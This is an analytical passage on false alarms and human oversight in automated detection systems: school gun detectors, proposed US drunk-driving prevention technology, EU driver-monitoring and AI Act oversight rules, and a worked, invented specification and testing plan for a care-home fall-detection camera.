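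The inspector general recommended reviewing how many people receive alerts, having everyone use Omnilert's app instead of text messages, and holding training twice a year. Investigators had heard that administrators were trained in person before the system went live, but couldn't verify this because there were no attendance logs. The district accepted the recommendations and retrained its administrators.

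Training helps only if people remember it at the right moment. In *Omnilert*, the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, which represents the students, proposes firmer controls. The software would log cancellations directly in the police dispatch system, dispatchers would have to check an alert's status before sending anyone, and designated reviewers would have to agree before anyone overrode a cancellation. Although the group represents one side in the lawsuit, these measures address the failure at Kenwood more directly than another training session would. The district did have a protocol, which its reviewers followed, although the lawsuit claims there were "no standards or protocols" against false alerts (quoted in Griffith, 2026, *Students sue Baltimore County schools after AI weapons detection mistook chips*).

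### The finding of no bias

Allen and his friends are Black, and the inspector general had received complaints that the software flagged students of colour and disadvantaged students more than others. The office concluded that Omnilert "did not show any bias". It said this was because the software looks only at moving objects and does not consider race or gender.

That only weakly supports the conclusion, because an image of an object in someone's hand also shows the hand. In the animation tests described earlier, changing only a figure's skin changed some models' labels. It is unknown whether Omnilert's software has this problem.

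Allen's grandfather, Lamont Davis, still believes that racial bias played a part. He doubts that the technology works properly on Black people, especially those with darker skin. He also asks whether the principal would have contacted the police if the boys had been white. Testing the software can't answer that second question, because it concerns the principal's decision. A review of which alerts principals report to the police, and which students they involve, might reveal a pattern, but it couldn't establish what would have happened in this case.

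### A clarinet in Florida

Seven weeks later, on 9 December 2025, a human check failed in a different way after a ZeroEyes detector flagged a student at Lawton Chiles Middle School in Oviedo, Florida. The police report, cited in WKMG's *Why AI, and a student with a clarinet* (2025), describes a boy in camouflage and a tactical vest holding a clarinet "in the position of a shouldered rifle". He had dressed up for a themed day at school.

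ZeroEyes sends images of possible guns to its headquarters for a person to verify. In this case, human reviewers confirmed the threat and alerted the police, according to Reason's *Brickbat* (2025). The school locked down, and an officer searched classrooms without finding anyone. Dispatchers then told the officer that a closer look suggested the object was a band instrument, according to Zalaznick's *A school locked down after AI flagged a gun*.

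Police still responded at Kenwood even though the reviewers had correctly found no gun. The reviewers in Oviedo wrongly confirmed a gun, but the officer learned of the mistake during the search. These reviewers had a harder picture to judge, and they probably didn't know about the dress-up day, though a teacher would have. Asking someone at the school first might have prevented the lockdown, but it would also have delayed the response to a real rifle. In both schools, the way a student held an object contributed to the alert, as outstretched arms did in the weapon tests at Cannes.

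The superintendent said the system had worked as intended. That is true if its purpose is to flag anything that looks like a rifle, but by that standard, flagging a convincing lookalike would never be a failure. In a letter to families, the principal asked them to talk to their children about "the dangers of pretending to have a weapon". The letter mentioned the instrument but not the costume, so parents had less information about why a reviewer had mistaken it for a gun.

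### The gun that the cameras missed

On 22 January 2025, a 17-year-old shot and killed a fellow student in the cafeteria of Antioch High School in Nashville, Tennessee, and then killed himself. The school's Omnilert software gave no warning. Musa's *This AI technology was supposed to detect guns in school* reports that, according to the district, the shooter's position relative to the cameras kept the system from activating. Omnilert's chief executive said that the gun had not been visible.

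The company later told WPLN News that school officials had put the software on only about a quarter of the school's cameras, including one in the cafeteria that pointed at a different part of the room. That camera later raised an alert when police officers drew their guns, which Omnilert considers proof that the software was working. A wounded student who is suing the company argues in his complaint that it failed to adequately disclose how much detection depends on camera placement, distance, lighting and whether the weapon is visible.

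Omnilert may be right that its software didn't malfunction, but the school's system still missed a gun. The chance of a warning before the first shot is

$$\Pr(\text{warning})=\Pr(\text{gun in view in time})\times\Pr(\text{software detects it}\mid\text{in view in time})$$

As a hypothetical example, if a gun comes into view early enough on a camera that runs the software in 20% of shootings, and the software detects 95% of those guns, the school gets a warning in 19% of shootings. Even perfect detection would raise that only to 20%. Running the software on more cameras would help more, and Nashville has since done this, but a gun in a backpack wouldn't show up on any of them.

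Chad Marlow of the American Civil Liberties Union told Musa that gun detection software has "zero chance" of preventing a school shooting, because attackers usually reveal a gun just before using it. Omnilert says its system usually starts an emergency response within 20 seconds of detecting a weapon. That would be too slow to prevent a shot fired two seconds after the gun appeared, but the alert could still help police find the attacker. Marlow's claim is too strong for attackers who carry a visible weapon towards a building or through its corridors. The district believes the software would have helped in a case like the 2023 shooting at Nashville's Covenant School. Experts who spoke to Musa in early 2025 knew of no data showing that the software prevents school shootings.

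### Real guns, and the alerts nobody hears about

There are also reports of successes. *Can AI Technology Really Stop School Violence Before It Happens?* (Carder, 2026), an article in the security trade press, reports that an AI detection system identified six real firearms in one unnamed school district. According to Gizmodo, Nashville's school district said its system had detected guns before the Antioch shooting. A Baltimore County councilman said officials had shown him examples in which Omnilert "helped prevent bad outcomes", but the district's statement gave no details.

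These reports deserve some weight, because stopping one planned shooting could justify many false alarms. But a school board would need to know who was carrying the guns to judge the six detections, since a police officer's pistol is also a real firearm. It would also need to know the total number of alerts. Six real guns among 60 alerts would mean a precision of 10%, while six among 6,000 would mean 0.1%. The detection rate would depend on how many other guns entered the schools unnoticed.

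News reports can't supply these numbers because they leave out incidents that attract no attention. A false alert that ends with a child in handcuffs makes the news, but one that a reviewer cancels in two minutes doesn't. Misses are even harder to count. If a student carries a pistol in a bag all day and takes it home, there may be no record that the system missed it. Omnilert says that more than 600 schools use its product, but dividing the known incidents by 600 would only show how often errors are publicized.

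Investigations are much better at tracing how a mistake passes from one person to another. A laboratory test on the Kenwood footage would have recorded one false alarm by the software, and a test of the district's reviewers would have recorded one correct cancellation. Neither would have shown that the principal could miss the cancellation and set off an armed response.

Brief accounts can misstate how a false alert led to a lockdown. OECD's *AI Weapon Detector Triggers False Lockdown at Florida School* (2025), an entry in a database of AI incidents, includes an AI-generated explanation that the system "automatically triggered" the lockdown, but human reviewers had approved the alert first. Anyone relying on the entry might conclude that the school needed a human reviewer.

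## Writing and testing a rule for when to act

The gun detectors in schools could only alert people, but in 2021 the US Congress ordered a system that acts by itself. An infrastructure law passed that year requires the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) to mandate technology in new cars that detects an impaired driver and prevents or limits driving. The technology can monitor how the person drives, measure whether their blood alcohol is at or above the legal limit, or do both. It also has to be passive, which NHTSA interprets as working without the occupants doing anything. That rules out the breath-test interlocks that many states require for convicted drunk drivers.

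The deadline for the rule was November 2024, with a possible extension of up to three years. NHTSA's *Advanced Impaired Driving Prevention Technology* (2026), a February report to Congress, explains why there was still no standard. In two reviews in 2024, the agency found no product on sale that detected alcohol impairment both accurately and passively. It also lacked an objective test for such a product and had not decided what a car should do after detecting a drunk driver. The report gives no date for a rule.

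*KILL-SWITCH UPDATE* (Fix, 2026) reports that NHTSA had still not formally proposed a rule by late October. The House voted 268 to 164 in January against removing the law's funding. In June, its Appropriations Committee approved an amendment that would deny money for the rule and say only that the transportation secretary "may study" the technology, according to the campaign group Mothers Against Drunk Driving (MADD, 2026). The committee passed the spending bill containing the amendment by 34 votes to 27, according to Bloomberg Government's *House Panel Moves Bill Blocking Drunk Driving ‘Kill Switch’* (2026), but a committee vote does not by itself change the law.

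The missed deadline is weak evidence that the technology isn't ready, because NHTSA misses many deadlines. By December 2024 it had completed 38 of the 57 rules that Congress had ordered in three transport laws since 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service's *NHTSA’s Authorities and Rulemaking Process*. NHTSA's figures on errors are a better reason for caution.

### One error in a thousand

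NHTSA cites estimates of 227 billion driving trips and 127 million episodes of alcohol-impaired driving in the United States each year. If each episode is one trip, about one trip in 1,800 involves an impaired driver. Suppose every car had a system that correctly classified 99.9% of sober drivers and 99.9% of impaired ones.

| Driver | Trips a year | Trips the system stops |
|---|---|---|
| Impaired | 127 million | 126.9 million |
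| Sober | 226.9 billion | 226.9 million |

Only about 36% of the stops would be correct. A sober driver who made 1,000 trips a year would lose the use of the car about once a year.

NHTSA writes that 99.9% accuracy could produce "millions to tens of millions" of errors a year, well below 227 million, but it doesn't show its calculation. It may have been considering the first years of a mandate, when few cars would have the system. If one trip in 20 were in an equipped car, there would be about 11 million false stops. NHTSA knows of no technology that anyone claims is close to 99.9% accurate. At 99%, if every trip were in an equipped car, there would be 2.3 billion false stops, and about 5% of stops would be correct.

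The result also depends on comparing an estimate of impaired driving for 2020 with an estimate of trips for 2022. One episode of impaired driving may include several trips. If there were twice as many impaired trips as estimated, 53% of stops would be correct at 99.9% accuracy.

The carmakers' trade association warned regulators in 2024 that false positives on one trip in 10,000 could affect thousands of sober drivers a day, according to the Associated Press article *Mandatory driver impairment sensors clear a funding hurdle, but are they ready?*. If every car had the system, that would be about 62,000 drivers a day. But if the system still caught 99.9% of impaired drivers, about 85% of its stops would be correct, a far higher share than for the shop and school detectors.

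Even a precision of 36% might be good enough, because drunk driving does so much harm. In 2023, 12,429 people died in US crashes in which at least one driver was at or over the limit. The insurer-funded Insurance Institute for Highway Safety estimates that the technology would save more than 10,000 lives a year. NHTSA puts the full economic cost of a road death at about $14.1 million, so 10,000 deaths cost about $141 billion. Dividing that by 227 million false stops gives about $620. By the expected-cost rule, the lives saved would justify the system if the average false stop did less harm than that. At 99% accuracy, that threshold falls to about $62.

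A sober office worker whose car won't start may lose a taxi fare and an hour's pay. The harm could be much greater for a nurse on call or someone trying to get away from a violent partner. An average hides these differences, and it also hides whether the same person is misread repeatedly. If a camera misreads a driver's eyes every morning, that driver can't use the car they bought.

### Refusing to start and stopping on the road

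NHTSA thinks preventing a car from moving is probably an effective response if the system detects alcohol before the trip begins. The choice is harder once the car is moving. The December 2024 edition of NHTSA's *Advanced Impaired Driving Prevention Technology* warns that another vehicle could hit a car that stops in its lane, or that the impaired driver could be stranded in an unfamiliar area. So on a motorway, even a correct detection can lead to a death if the response is wrong. The 2023 edition lists responses NHTSA was studying, including warnings, reduced speed and stopping on the shoulder.

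The choice of sensor partly determines which responses are available. A breath or touch sensor could give a reading before the car moves, but a system that looks for swerving can give one only once the person is driving, when acting on it is most dangerous.

Swerving also has innocent causes. Representative Thomas Massie, who led the effort to remove the funding, gives the example of a mother who swerves in a snowstorm to avoid a neighbour's pet, after which her car classifies her as impaired and shuts down. The car would have detected a real swerve but drawn the wrong conclusion about its cause. A designer could make this mistake less likely by requiring a pattern of bad steering over several minutes before the car acts, but that would leave a drunk driver on the road for longer.

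It would help more if a passive sensor screened every trip and the car asked for a breath test only when the sensor detected signs of alcohol. If the breath test wrongly failed 1% of sober drivers, caught 99% of impaired ones, and made its mistakes independently of the sensor, false stops would fall from 227 million to about 2.3 million, and 98% of stops would be correct. Sober drivers would still have to take 227 million breath tests a year. The assumption of independence is also optimistic, because alcohol vapour from mouthwash or a drunk passenger might trigger both devices. It is unclear, too, whether a test that needs the driver's cooperation would satisfy a law that requires passive detection.

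### A test that gives the same answer twice

American vehicle standards need tests that are objective and practicable. When a manufacturer certifies a car, it must be able to know for certain whether the car will pass if NHTSA tests it. For breath sensors, NHTSA has built a prototype device that simulates an impaired person's exhalation, so a laboratory can repeat the same breath. The agency is exploring a similar device for touch sensors.

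Nobody has an equivalent for a camera that infers drunkenness from glances and facial features. Two people with the same blood alcohol can look and drive quite differently, and so may the same person on different nights. A laboratory could build a dummy with drooping eyelids, but a manufacturer might then train its camera to recognise the dummy. The fall detectors that did well on volunteers and badly on patients had a similar problem.

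Automatic emergency braking is a useful comparison because it also acts without asking. NHTSA issued a standard for it in 2024 because testers can reproduce the danger on a track, using a stationary car or a dummy pedestrian, for example, at a known speed. Even so, the agency proposed in November 2026 to move the compliance date from 2029 to 2031, saying the technology had progressed less than expected, according to *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* (Perez, 2026).

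### The case against waiting

Safety advocates reply that the delay also leads to deaths. A drunk driver killed five of Rana Abbas Taylor's relatives in 2019, and the law's drunk-driving provision is named after her family. She told the Associated Press that when manufacturers ask for more time, she hears "More people need to die before we're willing to fix this."

MADD's fact sheet *HALT Drunk Driving Law* argues that the technology already exists. Carmakers received the design of a breath-based sensor in 2025. Seeing Machines, which makes driver-monitoring cameras, announced the same year that its system could detect alcohol impairment. Its competitor Smart Eye says that two Japanese models will include Smart Eye's version in 2028. MADD estimates an initial cost of $150 to $200 per car for the breath sensor and as little as a few dollars for a software update to existing cameras.

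These announcements are good evidence that companies can build something, but none of them gives an error rate. MADD also says that the law affects only people who drive drunk or high, which would be true only if the system had no false alarms. MADD has a better case for rejecting the "kill switch" label that opponents use, because the law doesn't authorise the government to shut down a car remotely. But Massie's objection doesn't depend on remote control, since a car that strands a sober driver without any outside command does the same harm.

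The advocates' best argument is the $620 calculation. It suggests that regulators shouldn't insist on near-perfect accuracy if a false stop only means that the machine won't start. It also gives manufacturers a reason to publish their error rates, which would show how close they are to being accurate enough.

### Rules that ask mainly for warnings

NHTSA's *Advanced Impaired Driving Prevention Technology* (2024), a request for public comment, points out that an alert may help a distracted or drowsy driver pay attention but won't make a drunk driver sober. European rules are most developed for distraction, where a warning can work.

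The European Union has required a system that warns distracted drivers in new car models since July 2024, and in every new car sold since July 2026. The regulation describes where the driver's eyes are pointing, which avoids having to define distraction. The car must warn a driver who looks down, roughly towards the lap or the lower part of the dashboard, for about 3.5 seconds at speeds above 50 km/h, or 6 seconds between 20 and 50 km/h. Someone reading a text message and someone hunting for a dropped toll ticket get the same warning. This is acceptable because both should look up, and a needless beep does little harm.

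NHTSA worries that alerts with a fixed time limit could teach drivers that looking away is fine as long as they look back at the road before the limit. At 100 km/h, a car travels almost 100 metres in 3.5 seconds.

Euro NCAP, which publishes star ratings for new cars, has separate driver-monitoring tests for a single long glance away from the road, of three to four seconds, and for repeated short glances that add up to 10 seconds within half a minute. It also tests for phone use, drowsiness, closed eyes and a driver who has stopped responding. Manufacturers have to show that the system works by day and night, with and without glasses, and for drivers who differ in age, sex, height and skin tone. This range is wider than in most of the recognition tests described earlier.

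Euro NCAP also gives a car points for making its emergency braking more sensitive when it reads the driver as distracted. If the reading is wrong, the driver will hardly notice the change. The car can earn more points by coming to a controlled stop when the driver doesn't respond to warnings. It therefore acts gently on weak evidence and stops only after the driver has had a chance to respond.

According to MADD, Euro NCAP was due to begin awarding points for impairment detection in mid-2026. A rating scheme can reward detection before a regulator can require it, because a car with a mediocre detector loses a few points but stays on sale. NHTSA is considering using its own consumer ratings in a similar way. It is also planning research on a dashboard warning light for drunk driving, but in 2026 it was still seeking approval to collect the data.

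### What the EU means by human oversight

The EU's AI Act instead regulates how people oversee the system. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, stay alert to automation bias, override or reverse its decisions, and stop it. Organisations that use such a system must assign oversight to people with the necessary training and authority.

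This duty does not generally require a person to approve each action. A car could brake by itself and still comply if its design gave people adequate control in other ways. The Act is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in a crowd. Two qualified people normally have to confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

The duty was due to apply from 2 August 2026. That year, EU lawmakers agreed to postpone it to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as education and managing workers, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules. The ban on inferring emotions at work already applies.

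Article 14 would not have prevented the mistake at Kenwood, where trained people had the power to override the software and did so within two minutes. A workable rule must also specify how long a check may take, who is told the result and what happens if nobody answers.

### A specification for a care-home camera

Suppose a care home wants to use ceiling cameras in 20 bedrooms to detect residents who have fallen. The home, the software and all the figures below are invented. Carers already look in on each resident every hour at night, and the home has agreed to keep doing so.

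The system reports one event, "person on the floor", meaning that someone's head and hips have both been less than 40 cm above the floor for at least 20 seconds. Anyone watching the video can check this. The system doesn't have to decide how the person got there, as it would with the French category of a person on the ground "after a fall". The system may not label residents as "agitated" or "attention-seeking", or assess the staff. The bathrooms have no cameras, so the specification states that the system can't detect a fall there.

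The home judges that leaving a fallen resident until the next round is 19 times as bad as sending a carer to a room for nothing. The expected-cost rule then sets the alert threshold at a 5% probability that the resident has fallen. Residents and their families should have a say in this ratio, because residents lose sleep when a carer comes in at 3 a.m.

| Confidence that someone is on the floor | Response | Time limit |
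|---|---|---|
| Below 5% | None | – |
| 5% to 50% | Defer: keep watching, and ask through a speaker if the resident has agreed to one | After 30 seconds, alert a carer unless confidence has dropped below 5% |
| Above 50% | Alert the nearest carer | After 60 seconds without an answer, alert every carer on duty |
| Above 50%, with no carer in the room | Act: turn on the light and call the emergency services | 4 minutes after the first alert |

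The emergency call has a threshold of 50% because the home considers a needless call about as bad as leaving the resident until the next hourly round. If the rounds stopped, waiting would become much more dangerous and the home would have to lower the threshold.

If a resident says through the speaker that she is fine and wants to be left alone, the system doesn't send anyone, unless, according to her care plan, she can't reliably judge this. If she doesn't answer within 30 seconds, a carer goes to check.

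Opening the alert on a phone stops the ringing, but the clock keeps running until a carer records having seen the resident, either in the room or clearly on the live picture. If opening the alert also stopped the clock, a tired carer could silence the phone, mean to go in a minute, and forget.

Each alert has one page, and every message about the alert is a link to that page. The page shows the alert's current status above the picture. When a carer cancels an alert, everyone who received it gets a message with the same sound as the alert, and the emergency call is stopped if it hasn't gone out yet. If it has, the carer who cancelled has to phone the dispatcher, and the page stays red until that carer records the dispatcher's confirmation.

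Anyone who has only the same footage to go on must accept a cancellation. Someone who disagrees can raise a new alert only by giving a new observation, such as "I can hear her calling". A wrong cancellation is more dangerous here than at Kenwood, because it may leave someone on the floor. The system therefore checks again after five minutes and sends a new alert if the person is still there and no carer is in the room.

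**Logging.** For each event, the log records the confidence, the software version, the thresholds, the response, who opened the alert and when, and what the carer found. It includes events where the system deferred and then did nothing, because testers need those to find misses. The home deletes ordinary footage after 30 days but keeps the log for two years.

A resident, or someone acting for her, can see any clip of her and ask for a correction, because a record of several falls could lead the home to move her to a more expensive unit. A manager who was not on the shift decides each request within 14 days, and the home publishes how many succeed. Only a carer who has seen the resident can write "fall" in her care record. The home can't use response times from the log to discipline carers. If it did, carers would have a reason to record visits they had not yet made, and the software could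 become a high-risk worker-monitoring system under EU law.

**Switching off.** Any resident can have her camera removed. The home suspends the whole system if false alerts average more than two a day over a week, if a monthly test finds that it misses more than one staged event in ten, or if the supplier changes the software without telling anyone. A named manager on every shift can also turn it off immediately. If a camera stops working for any reason, carers' phones show the room as unwatched, because carers could otherwise take the lack of alerts to mean that nothing is wrong.

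### Staged events and sampled footage

Testing starts in an empty bedroom with padded mats and volunteers, some of them older. They slide off the bed, slump against the wall or end up on their knees behind a chair, because real falls often look like that. They also do harmless things that might cause a false alarm, such as kneeling to pray or looking for a slipper. Testers repeat everything in the dark, with a duvet on the floor, and with a second person in the room.

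If the system detects all 60 staged events, its miss rate on such events is probably below 5%, by the same calculation used for false alarms below. The miss rate for real falls could still be much higher, as the trials of fall detectors showed.

To count missed falls in real life, someone has to review footage. A person who can't get up stays in view, so the reviewer can look at one still image every ten minutes. For 20 rooms over 30 days, that is 86,400 images, or 24 hours of work at one second each. This would cover every occasion when a resident lay in view for more than ten minutes, and the cameras are mainly there to catch those falls. Watching randomly chosen hours of video would take far longer. If the 20 residents had 30 falls in their rooms in a year, a reviewer would have to watch nearly 6,000 hours to expect to see one.

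Reviewers will get bored and overlook some falls, as people do when targets are rare. The tester can measure how often this happens by mixing in images from the staged events. The method provides little information about residents who fell and got up within a few minutes. It also means strangers look at pictures of residents' bedrooms, so residents need to agree to it separately. Blurring their faces would be sensible if the reviewers can still do the job.

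### Calibration, groups and carers

The specification uses confidence only at 5% and 50%, so calibration matters most near those values. A tester could take 200 events with a confidence close to 5% and find out what happened in each. If the system is well calibrated, someone will have been on the floor in about 10 of them, and anything from 4 to 16 would be unsurprising. Finding 30 would mean the true figure is nearer 15% and the system is underconfident. If the tester found 14, they couldn't tell whether the true figure was 5% or 7%. The result applies only while residents fall about as often as they do now.

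A single home would find it difficult to measure results by group, because it may have only two wheelchair users and one resident with a severe tremor. The supplier should therefore recruit people with particular conditions, body sizes and skin tones for staged tests and report each group's results separately. Thirty events without a miss would put a group's miss rate below about 10%, so a difference between one group's 2% miss rate and another's 8% could easily go unnoticed.

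The home can count false alerts for each resident, which the supplier can't do. A woman who stretches on the floor every morning might account for half of them. The average for the home would look fine even though a carer came to her door every day. She could agree with the home to pause her camera while she stretches.

Trials with carers test the rest of the system. Over several weeks, the tester stages alerts during ordinary shifts, at unpredictable times and no more than a few a week. The tester measures how long carers take to reach the room and how often they wrongly cancel an alert. Some trials should happen when an agency worker is on a first shift or the wireless network is down. In others, one carer should cancel an alert while another is running to the room, so that the tester can check whether the cancellation reaches the second carer. Carers who know a trial is going on will probably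 respond faster than they would a year later, so the home should repeat the trials after launch.

### The silent pilot

Before carers receive any alerts, the system runs for 30 days and only records what it would have done, while the home carries on as before. This trial measures the false-alarm rate on real residents and collects images for the reviewers.

However, a fully silent pilot would be indefensible, because the software might log a resident as lying on the floor while nobody came. The system should therefore alert the senior carer if someone appears to have been down for five minutes and no carer has entered. The alerts will slightly compromise the experiment, because the senior carer will learn what they are like, but getting help to a resident matters more than cleaner data.

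If the pilot produces no false alarms, the true rate could still be above zero. Suppose that false alarms occur independently at a constant rate of λ per hour. The probability of seeing none in n hours is e^(−λn). The 95% upper limit is the rate at which a run that clean would have only a 5% chance:

$$e^{-\lambda n}=0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \lambda=\frac{\ln 20}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

Twenty cameras running for 30 days give 14,400 camera-hours. If there are no false alarms, the upper limit on their rate is 3/14,400, or about one every 4,800 camera-hours. For this home, that means one every ten days. The same formula works for separate trials, so 60 staged events without a miss give an upper limit on the miss rate of about 3/60, or 5%. If the pilot produces five false alarms, the 3 in the formula becomes about 10.5, and the limit for the home is roughly one every three days, still well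 within its maximum of two a day.

The emergency call is much harder to test. Suppose the home will tolerate one false call a year. A month without a false call is compatible with a true rate of up to three a month, or 36 a year. To lower that upper limit to one a year, the home would need three years without a false call. So the pilot can justify switching on the alerts but not the calls. Until there is more evidence, the system should respond to the last step in the table by ringing an on-call manager outside the building, who can decide whether to send an ambulance.

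The supplier could get the evidence sooner by combining one month of data from 36 similar homes. This assumes the homes are similar and that false calls are as likely in that month as in any other. A pilot in June won't include the dark afternoons of December or the grandchildren who play on the floor at Christmas. It also can't measure how carers respond to alerts, because they receive so few. And if the supplier updates the model, the hours recorded with the old version no longer count towards n.
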